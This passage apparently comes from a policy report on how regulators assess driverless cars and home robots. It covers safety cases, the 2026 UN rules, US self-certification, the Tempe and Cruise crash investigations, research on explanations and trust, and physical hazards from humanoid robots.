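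Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, so that the people responsible for an aircraft would think about its dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby's defeaters address the same problem by making the search for faults part of writing the case. Defenders of safety cases can also reply that developers supply most of the evidence under any system of certification, and that a written argument at least exposes their reasoning to criticism.

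SMIRK's safety case supports both sides. Its developers announced in the title that the system was safe, and they compared a result with a looser limit than the one they had first set. But an outsider can find this discrepancy, and the difference in results between men and women, because the developers published their requirements as well as their results. Defeaters and open reasoning answer much of Leveson's objection, provided someone with no stake in the result reads the case closely. Commercial pressure makes such a reading harder to arrange. Even in this research project, industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

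Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is scarce. Leveson complained that most papers on safety cases explained how to write one or gave the author's opinion of the method, without data on whether it worked. A 2017 report for NASA, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, examined the claimed benefits using more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. Interviews can show that engineers find the method useful, but they can't establish that it reduces injuries.

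Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha fire that killed 167 people in 1988. Accidents before and after this requirement can be compared, but the reforms after the fire also changed equipment, management and the regulator, so a fall in accidents would not show how much the safety cases had contributed.

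## What regulators ask for and what they can check

Countries differ in who decides whether to accept a safety case, and when. In the EU and Japan, an authority approves each type of vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly intervenes after something has gone wrong. The table compares five approaches, including one from aviation and one from medicine.

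| Approach | What the company must show | Who examines it | Must the company explain the learned component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | Before sale, that the car is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Afterwards, how it performs in service. | A national authority or a designated assessor | No specific requirement |
| US federal law | Before sale, that parts such as brakes and lamps meet federal standards | The manufacturer, with NHTSA investigating later | No |
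| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Before use, that the car can drive itself safely and legally. Afterwards, that it still does. | The transport ministry, and inspectors after an incident | No, but officials can demand information |
| EU aviation guidance | Before approval, that the data, the training and the installed network meet set objectives | The EU's aviation safety agency | Yes, to a degree that depends on the use |
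| US plans for changing medical AI | Before an update, which changes it will make and how it will test them | The Food and Drug Administration | No specific requirement |

### The UN rules of June 2026

The rules that a UN vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 apply to automated driving systems, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person. According to UN News, a manufacturer has to provide:

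- a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks, which auditors examine
- simulators and other test environments that meet strict credibility criteria
- evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk
- continuous monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use
- a recorder in each car that stores safety-relevant data.

A co-chair of the group that drafted these rules said they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a website that indexes UN vehicle documents. A developer therefore can't win approval just by training a car to pass a published set of scenarios. But where there is no pass mark, officials have to judge whether the developer's argument is convincing, which takes more expertise than reading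 a test result.

The main benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply this benchmark, and does not presume that any approach is better than another.

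The choice of approach can decide whether a crash counts as a failure. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs 7.1 metres to brake. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds travels 7.5 metres before braking and just stops in time, while one who takes a second travels 10 metres and hits the pedestrian. A manufacturer that assumes a one-second reaction can excuse this collision, so the authority has to notice the assumption and decide whether it is reasonable.

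A proposal from 10 June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the coverage and limits of each simulation tool. For tools that generate video, the documentation should include whether the detector misses the same pedestrians in the video as it does on real streets.

The European Commission has presented research on possible warning signs for monitoring vehicles in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The researchers used SHRP2, a US collection of recorded human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When comparing a random crash with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88 per cent of the time (a score of 0.883). Crashes are so rare that most warnings would still come from harmless driving. The measure also leaves out anyone the car never detected.

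### When the UN rules take effect

News reports differed on when the rules would take effect. UN News expected them to do so in about a month, while an AFP news agency report in The Korea Herald quoted a UN official who expected January 2027. The forum had adopted the same requirements in two votes, under two international agreements with different legal effects.

UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement that the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the agreement's members on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members object. That would take 13 objections, which is unlikely because the members that voted in June were unanimous. However, a member can give notice that it will not apply the regulation when it takes effect.

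Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the US, China and Canada. It has no common starting date, because each country decides whether and how to write it into its own law. Vorano (2026) reports in *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* that Canada will have to develop its own rules within the next few years. China's delegate told a UN meeting in January that China's version would add more detailed provisions.

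### Self-certification in the United States

Two days after the US voted for the global text, NHTSA withdrew its own proposal for overseeing automated vehicles. US manufacturers don't need federal approval before they sell a car. They certify that it meets federal safety standards, and NHTSA can then test cars on the market, investigate defects and order recalls. The standards cover brakes, lamps, windows and other parts, but no federal safety rule covers automated driving.

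Under a proposed update to the brake standard, NHTSA would measure the stopping distance of a car without a brake pedal from the moment the driving system sends its braking command, according to Mondaq (2026). A car with excellent brakes would pass even if it often failed to detect pedestrians and so didn't brake for them.

AV STEP, the proposal NHTSA withdrew, was for a voluntary programme in which companies would have reported data and made some of it public in return for possible exemptions from federal standards. Independent assessors would have helped judge safety. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, warned that for most applicants the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit. Commenters also disagreed about the assessors. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, wanted the programme to be mandatory. NHTSA concluded that too few companies would join.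 This is a good reason to drop a voluntary programme and an equally good reason to consider a mandatory one, because the companies that most need scrutiny have the least incentive to volunteer.

On 30 July 2026, NHTSA granted its first commercial exemption for a robotaxi to Zoox, whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, lamps, brakes and glass, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton (2026). It allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years (Land Line, *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles*, 2026). A condition of the exemption lets NHTSA issue Operational Authorizations, which it can update and expand as the driving system matures. Zoox still needs permission from individual states.

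The condition lets NHTSA influence how Zoox uses its driving software, but only because the vehicle doesn't meet hardware rules. A company that installs its software in a conventional car needs no exemption, so it isn't subject to this kind of oversight, even if its software is weak. NHTSA can investigate that company only after a problem occurs, as it did with Waymo after its cars passed stopped school buses.

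NHTSA has started work on standards for the driving itself. It is funding a three-year, $5 million project with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering standards body SAE, to gather data for them. Separately, it plans a rule on performance assessment (RIN 2127-AM99) that would include "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests of driving skills and measures of safety outcomes. NHTSA scheduled a first request for public comment, an early step towards a binding rule, for October 2026. It also arranged a workshop for 1 and 2 December 2026 on exemptions, regulation and the progress of its guidance, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

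Repeatable tests suit self-certification, because a manufacturer must be able to check its own compliance. But developers can train for these tests, as they can for any fixed catalogue of scenarios. Measures of safety outcomes may matter more for rare failures, provided companies have to report how far their cars drive.

### The UK's two tests

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation step to ordinary vehicle approval. The government can authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and a named company must take continuing responsibility for how it drives. The act also requires the government to publish safety principles, which aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these cars.

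The two aims resemble the careful-driver standard and the positive risk balance. Those standards led to different conclusions about the hypothetical fleet that halved serious injuries but hit more pedestrians.

The act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This matters because officials mostly see what a company chooses to give them. Inspectors can investigate incidents to prevent others, without having to establish who was to blame.

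### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes furthest in stating what developers should do with a learned component. Conventional engineers describe their process as a V: they break requirements down on the left side, build the software at the bottom, and test it against the requirements on the way up the right side. Cima and colleagues describe a W-shaped version for neural networks, which EASA developed with Daedalean. It adds these steps in the middle:

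1. Developers turn the requirements into a specification for the data, then collect and label separate sets for training and testing.
2. They train the network and test it on data it has not seen.
3. They install it on the aircraft's computer and test it again.
4. They check independently that they used the data correctly throughout.

The second round of tests is necessary because the aircraft's computer differs from the one used for training. Developers may have to compress the network or round its numbers to make it fit, and a network that found 99 per cent of nearby aircraft on the training computer might then find fewer in flight. Cars have the same problem, and a developer who reports only results from the training computer has not tested the network as it will run in the product.

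EASA's guidance separates explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for the pilot. A pilot who receives a warning about another aircraft has seconds to decide whether to act, so the display might show where the system detected the aircraft and how certain the detection is. EASA began with systems that assist a person and planned to move towards autonomous ones later. People need explanations like the pilot's when they have a decision to make, so the need doesn't simply increase with autonomy. A robotaxi passenger has no decision to make, but a remote worker may have to confirm that a junction is clear.

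### Agreeing changes in advance

Learned components create another problem for regulators because developers keep retraining them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers agree changes with it in advance. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on their use for AI in December 2024. A plan lists the intended changes and explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software and test the result. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If an update stays within the plan and passes its tests, the company can release it without a new application.

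For example, a company whose software detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from new machines. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one on a separate set of scans, without raising more false alarms. To make the software detect tumours too, the company would have to submit a new application, because that changes what the device is for.

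This approach would help with driverless cars, whose software changes long before any version has driven far enough to show that it is safe. A regulator could agree beforehand that a retrained detector must pass stated tests at dusk and then be installed first in a small part of the fleet. But repeated attempts weaken any test. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a developer submits 12 such versions in a year and the results are independent, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data for each one, and the developer should have to report the versions that failed.

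### Whether the law demands an explanation

The UN rules are technology neutral, according to Siddartha Khastgir in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The same requirements therefore apply to modular cars and to end-to-end ones, which are harder to inspect.

Japan raised this difference in a paper for the UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, Japan is concerned that people have limited insight into the decisions of end-to-end systems, may struggle to reproduce those decisions, and have difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and finally consider amending the rules. In the US, NHTSA has listed 15 possible chapters for its updated voluntary guidance, including chapters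 on safety cases, remote assistance and emergency crews. None is specifically about explaining what a learned component did.

EU law requires some explanation of AI systems, but legislators wrote the requirements mainly for uses other than vehicles and robots. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Cars are mostly exempt because they have their own approval law, although the European Commission must take the requirement into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions, such as credit scores. A pedestrian probably could not use that right to find out why a car did not brake.

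Developers could also meet a general duty to explain too easily, by handing over heat maps or the model's written account of its own driving without showing that either reflects how the model made its decisions. A duty to keep the exact software version and all its inputs would be more useful, because engineers could then rerun the failure and change one thing at a time. A draft from May 2026 would require the recorder to keep images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would cover the whole sequence in the Tempe crash, but images alone may not be enough to rerun a model that also uses radar, lidar and its own earlier calculations.

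### Whether officials can judge the evidence

Under the 1958 agreement, once one member country approves a car, manufacturers can sell it in the others without further checks. In January 2026, Switzerland's delegate asked whether the requirements for expert knowledge also apply to the authorities that accept another country's approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK's delegate replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. Accepting each other's approvals saves dozens of countries from repeating the same work, but a poor review in one country puts people in the others at risk.

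Countries are trying to make their reviews more alike. In October 2026, officials held the first of a series of UN workshops on applying the rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed harmonising audits of safety management and requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Such a plan would have been useful in San Francisco's power cut. The UK has suggested considering how cars should perform when the remote support they rely on is unavailable.

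Even expert officials can examine only part of a safety case. Suppose a case relies on 1,000 test records, 20 of which don't support the claims made for them. An official who checks 50 at random has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20, and checking 150 raises the chance to 96 per cent. If only one record fails to support its claim, but the whole case depends on it, an official who checks 150 has a 15 per cent chance of finding it. Officials therefore do better to begin with the evidence behind the most important claims, and they need to understand the argument to know which claims those are.

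Regulators often get technical expertise from industry. Hunton advises companies that the SAE project is their chance to define standards for NHTSA instead of waiting for NHTSA to impose them. Engineers at these companies know the technology best, but their employers benefit from standards that their cars already meet. Publicly funding independent test engineers and publishing the data behind each proposed standard would reduce this dependence.

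### The charge that audits certify paperwork

Critics of approval based on management systems say that auditors check whether a company follows its procedures, not whether its product is safe. In one medical case, TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, audited the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, while PIP was filling many implants with cheap industrial silicone. The auditors examined procedures and documents but did not test the implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

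Fixed tests can fail as well. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running.

The UN rules allow authorities to run their own tests to confirm a manufacturer's results, which partly answers the critics. Even a few tests can refute a claim of a very low failure rate. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its detector finds a pedestrian too late in at most 1 encounter in 10,000. If an official runs 20 surprise tests and the car fails two, the claim is almost certainly false for encounters like those, because a detector that good would fail two or more tests in only about two of every million sets of 20. If the car passes all 20, the result shows only that its failure rate in such encounters is probably below about 14 per cent, which is far from confirming the claim. The tests are most useful when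 officials choose conditions that the company has not rehearsed, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark wall.

FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the start of a framework that will evolve and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. That caution is right, because approval under the rules means that an authority found the company's argument and procedures acceptable, and much of the evidence about rare failures will come only from monitoring on the road.

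### Trade secrets

Manufacturers submit their safety cases to an authority or assessor, so the public does not automatically see them. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of the contents private. Details of the training data could help a competitor, and a list of images the detector gets wrong could help an attacker.

Neither reason applies to the number of miles a fleet drives, how many crashes it has or how often it passes a stopped school bus. Waymo already publishes its mileage. Regulators could require all companies to publish these figures without making them reveal anything important about how their software works.

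Information about the design is harder to make public, but companies can still show it to officials. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's highest court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person affected may see. For cars, the authority could examine the network and its data in confidence.

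Companies should also publish the main claims in their safety cases, including the numerical limits. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how to build a detector from a limit of 1 late detection in 10,000 encounters. If companies published their limits before testing, outsiders could tell whether a company had loosened a limit after seeing the results.

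## Explaining failures to investigators and the public

When a driverless car injures someone, the victim, the regulator and the car's engineers all want an explanation, but they often have different questions. Investigators can use recorded data to answer some of these without explaining how the learned component works.

| Question | What usually settles it | Is an account of the learned component needed? |
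|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Video, sensor recordings, and logs of speed, steering and braking | No |
| Which component erred? | The saved outputs of each component, compared with the video | No, if the car has separate components |
| Why did it err? | Written rules, or experiments on a trained part | Often |
| Will it happen again? | Tests of the repaired version in many similar situations | It helps engineers choose the tests |
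| Who is responsible? | The duties and conduct of people and companies | Rarely |

The crash recorder in an ordinary US car typically stores about five seconds of data on speed, accelerator and brakes. It can show that a car didn't brake, but not whether its software had detected anyone. Some cars with partial automation record little more. In 2024, two Ford SUVs using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles and killed three people. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) noted that no federal rule requires such systems to record data during a crash.

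### Tempe, second by second

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 recorded enough data for investigators to reconstruct what its software computed as she walked across the road. The NTSB published the reconstruction in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
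| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

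Two rules made the software predict the woman's path wrongly as her label changed. The software gave most objects a goal based on their label, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle to travel along its lane. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever the label changed, so it kept losing the few consecutive positions that would have shown she was moving sideways towards the car's lane.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the car to delay braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. It didn't warn the operator during that second. After the delay, it still didn't brake hard, because the design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision. The car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

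Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second squared each second. By the NTSB's figures, and assuming brakes that respond instantly, a car that started braking at 1.2 seconds under this limit would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour. Under the limit Uber adopted afterwards, four times as high, it would have hit her at about 23 miles an hour.

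The NTSB established all this from logs and design rules, without examining a neural network's weights. According to the NTSB, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. This helps explain why the software predicted her path wrongly, but it does not fully explain why the software classified her as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another.

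Uber could fix the prediction rules without answering that question. Its new software keeps an object's past positions when the label changes, and allows for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which detected her 88 metres away and braked in time. This is some evidence that the same crash would not happen again, but Uber ran the simulation itself, and one recreated scene is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians on other roads.

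The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The agency doesn't assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in claims for damages. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. A better explanation of the classifier would not have changed what she was doing, but it might have affected how people judged Uber's share of the responsibility.

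### Twenty feet in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. A report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's public utilities regulator includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her, the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The car then responded worse than an attentive driver would have.

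By the time of impact, the lidar sensors used to locate a collision could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car, although she was in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision made the car try to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane labelled wrongly, so the software rejected the place where the car had stopped and drove on. The car reached 7.7 miles an hour and dragged her about 20 feet. It stopped only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a malfunction.

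The car had also lost track of her as a pedestrian shortly before impact. Exponent found that this made no difference to the dragging, because the software responded in the same way to a collision with anything that was not a vehicle. An explanation of the network that recognises pedestrians would therefore not have shown why the car dragged her.

According to Exponent, correcting either the car's judgement of the direction of impact or its map would have prevented the dragging. But correcting only the map may be a poor fix for the whole fleet, because it would protect only people hit when the car is already in the outermost lane. In any other lane, a car that mistook a frontal collision for a side one could still pull over with someone underneath.

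Readers outside the company can follow this chain of events but cannot check all of it. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, says that the technical analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and software tools and says it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the design.

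### What Cruise told the regulators

The rest of the report, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, concerns what Cruise disclosed. More than 100 employees had learned about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, but not to mention the dragging unless asked. Connection problems interrupted the video in several meetings. In the meeting with NHTSA, the presenter paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed it.

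NHTSA received the full video a few hours later. But the written report Cruise submitted that day left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. In a second report a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. A paralegal had prepared that report, and Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that a lawyer had reviewed it. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report to NHTSA until 3 November, after its owner, General Motors, pressed it to. By then California had suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers.

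Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a preoccupation with correcting news stories that held the Cruise car responsible for the first impact. It found no evidence that employees had deliberately misled regulators. But Cruise later admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors deferred the case for three years. Companies sometimes accept such terms to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove what individual employees intended. Quinn Emanuel's finding is also limited, because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators.

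Cruise knew the missing fact within hours from a video and its own logs, so better methods for explaining neural networks would not have helped the regulators obtain it.

### Whether an end-to-end car leaves the same trail

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash because the car saved a label and a predicted path for the pedestrian at each step. A fully end-to-end car might have saved only its sensor data, its planned path and its movements. Those records would show that its planned path led into her, but not whether it had failed to detect her or had predicted that she would stop.

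Investigators of the Tempe crash could read the rule that deleted the pedestrian's past positions. If a trained network had ignored her movement, there would be no such rule to find. Investigators would have to rerun the model on the recorded data with the bicycle removed, the street brightened or the pedestrian moved to a crosswalk, and check whether the planned path changed.

The available accounts of investigations from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern who was in control, so they do not yet properly test whether investigators can explain the software's behaviour. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) is about a car whose driving software Tesla describes as an end-to-end network. Investigators did not need to explain how the network behaved to find that the driver had overridden it. If the software had been driving, they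 would have faced the harder question of why it acted as it did.

Remote workers can make it harder to tell who or what was controlling a vehicle when it crashed. Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold parts of its robotaxi crash reports as confidential business information. Newly released details suggest that remote operators were driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One car hit a metal fence and the other hit a construction barricade. Without the newly released details, an outsider could easily have blamed the driving software.

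One of the school bus violations in Austin also involved a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent remote staff the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The log shows who made the final mistake, but not why the software needed help with a bus that had flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. The worker's error also doesn't explain the other violations.

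The log also cannot show whether violations will continue. *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (International Business Times, 2026) states that in November 2026 federal regulators were investigating whether Waymo's software fix had worked, after reports of further illegal passes of school buses. Only a count of school bus encounters since the fix can show whether it worked.

### Explanations for passengers and pedestrians

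After the crash, Cruise spoke of rebuilding public trust. Stanford CIS objects that being trusted is different from being trustworthy. Experiments with explanations show how easily people's trust in a system can fail to match how trustworthy it is.

In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages on 64 people in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. People preferred hearing only the reason, but those who heard both drove most safely, despite having more negative feelings about the experience. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly.

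Timing also affects trust. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Na Du and colleagues (2019) gave 32 people simulated rides in which they received an explanation before the car acted, after it acted or not at all. In a fourth condition, people could approve or reject the action. Trust was higher when the explanation came before the action, but explaining earlier does not make a crash less likely.

Wrong explanations can lower people's trust in a car. In *What Did My Car Say?* (Robert Kaufman and colleagues, 2024), 232 participants rated a car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, even though it drove identically. Their reaction is reasonable if the system that steers the car also produces the explanations, but the lower ratings would be misleading if the explanations had little influence on the car's path, as tests suggest is the case for some vision-language-action models.

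Misplaced trust is more dangerous for pedestrians, who may step into the road because of a message. Anees Ahamed Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people make 50 crossings each in a simulator, where a display on the approaching car signalled that it was giving way. In two of the trials the display lit up but the car did not yield, and some participants walked out in front of it because they had learned from earlier trials that the signal was reliable.

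Telling people about a car's limits can work better than giving them reasons for its actions. In 2013, Tove Helldin and colleagues showed some of the 59 drivers in a simulator study how well the car could drive itself in the current conditions. These drivers trusted the car less than the others did, but took control faster when necessary. This information is useful to a driver, but a robotaxi passenger who learns that the car is having difficulty may have no way to help.

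All these studies used simulators, and several had small samples. Trust ratings also don't measure whether people understood the car well enough to predict when it would fail, which would be a better test of an explanation.

### How safe people want the cars to be

Surveys suggest that many people would not accept a car only slightly safer than the average driver. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan ran three studies with 4,566 people for *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). They attribute these high demands partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who thinks she crashes half as often as the average driver would expect a car with half the average crash rate to be only as safe as she is.

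Trust in self-driving cars remains low. In a 2025 survey by the American Automobile Association, 13 per cent of US drivers said they would trust one to carry them, up from 9 per cent a year earlier. About six in ten said they were afraid to ride in one. The survey measured willingness to ride, so regulators cannot derive a safety target from it. People outside the car may care more about how it behaves near them than about its average crash rate.

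### A statement in plain language

A November 2026 opinion piece in Streetsblog proposes a "safety contract" that would explain in ordinary words how robotaxis behave around emergency crews, temporary traffic control, blocked lanes, school buses, cyclists and pedestrians. Manufacturers would identify situations in which normal driving rules may not apply and demonstrate what the car does in each, including when its confidence drops. The contract would also define what remote workers may authorise, how the company logs their decisions and how quickly it can withdraw their authority.

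The public could understand such a statement without knowing anything about neural networks, and check it against what happens on the street. A company might promise that its cars stay where they are after hitting a person. Cruise's car would have broken that promise whatever direction of impact its software had detected. Parents in Austin could likewise have checked a promise to stop for school buses against the school district's recordings.

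But a company can make promises only about situations its cars can recognise, and a short statement cannot list every exception. Publishing a measured failure rate with each promise would therefore make it more informative. The proposal calls for tests and demonstrations but sets no pass mark, so regulators would still have to decide how many broken promises to allow.

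## Robots without a fixed task or place

Several companies are developing general-purpose robots, many of them humanoid, to do whatever chores their owners request. One of these robots might have to clear up after dinner while a three-year-old plays in the room. A company can promise that its cars will stop for school buses because traffic law defines when a driver must stop, but no law defines how to tidy a kitchen.

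A driverless car's developer can draw its operational design domain on a map, and everyone on the road has traffic rules to follow. The developer can compare the car's crash rate with that of human drivers, and a fleet can drive millions of miles on similar streets. A kitchen robot has none of these advantages, and most validation methods depend on at least one of them.

| Method | What roads provide | What kitchens provide |
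|---|---|---|
| Risk target | Human crash rates per mile | Injury reports that are hard to turn into a rate |
| Operating record | Millions of comparable miles | Few hours, in homes that all differ |
| Scenario testing | Recorded traffic, which gives the frequency of each scenario | No comparable record of where people leave pans |
| Proof | A formula for a collision | No formula for a dangerous place to put a pan |
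| Runtime guard | A safe distance to keep and a stop to fall back on | Chores near people, and a stop that may cause a fall |
| Safety case | A stated domain | A domain that changes when the family buys a new appliance |

The missing data are hard to replace, as the risk target shows. A US surveillance system collects about 500,000 injury reports a year, according to *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), and time-use surveys could give a rough estimate of the hours people spend tidying. But if a child pulls a pan off a counter, the report may not record who put the pan there, so it is hard to calculate how often human tidying leads to burns.

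Explanation methods keep their input. Engineers can still move the pan in a recorded image, run the model again and compare the planned movements.

### Force, falls and hot pans

The most familiar hazard is a moving arm that hits someone. A simple model treats the body as a mass behind a spring. If the energy of the impact all goes into compressing the spring, the peak force is:

*F* = *v* × √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(person)

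Here *v* is the arm's speed, *k* is the stiffness of the part of the body it hits, and the masses are the effective masses in the impact. With rough, illustrative values, a 4-kilogram arm moving at half a metre per second hits an adult's chest (40 kilograms, 25 newtons per millimetre) with a force of about 150 newtons, and a small child's forehead (3 kilograms, 150 newtons per millimetre) with about 250 newtons. Halving the speed halves both forces. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, bases its force limits on tests with adults, so a manufacturer cannot simply apply them to a three-year-old. Force limits also give little protection if the robot is holding a knife.

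A fall releases far more energy. NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. If its weight were evenly spread, falling over would release about 250 joules, roughly 500 times the energy of the moving arm. NEO's soft padding would absorb some of this.

An emergency stop is harder to design for a robot that can fall over. A factory arm bolted to the floor can lock its brakes when someone cuts the power, but a robot that balances on two legs needs its motors to stay upright. Mint's *All alone with a robot* reports that a humanoid at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing lost its remote connection, collapsed on its back and thrashed about, and that staff had to pin it down to switch it off.

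A better fallback would be for the robot to crouch before cutting its power, but this works only while it can still balance. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the US robot maker Figure, describes a learned controller for the whole body. A robot built this way might depend on a learned component even to stop safely, whereas a car can brake in a straight line with conventional software. A wide wheeled base that stays upright without power would avoid the problem, but the robot could not climb stairs.

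The hot pan is a different kind of hazard because the robot makes no mistake in its movement. It grips the pan correctly, carries it slowly, touches nobody and sets it down near the edge of the counter. A minute later the child reaches up and pulls the handle. A guard that checks force, speed and distance would have allowed every step, and a test that scored only tidiness would have counted the trial as a success.

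### Changing the scene in simulation and the laboratory

Many of these robots run on vision-language-action models. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested several such models on simulated tasks, varying seven factors: object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of instructions, lighting, background and sensor noise. Modest changes, particularly to the camera viewpoint or starting position, reduced the success rate from 95 per cent to below 30 per cent.

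*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives separate results for a newer model, w²VLA, on the same benchmark.

| Change | Success rate | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | – |
| Reworded instruction | 88.6% | 0 |
| Sensor noise | 88.1% | 0.5 |
| Background | 87.5% | 1.1 |
| Lighting | 87.0% | 1.6 |
| Object layout | 67.3% | 21.3 |
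| Camera position | 9.8% | 78.8 |

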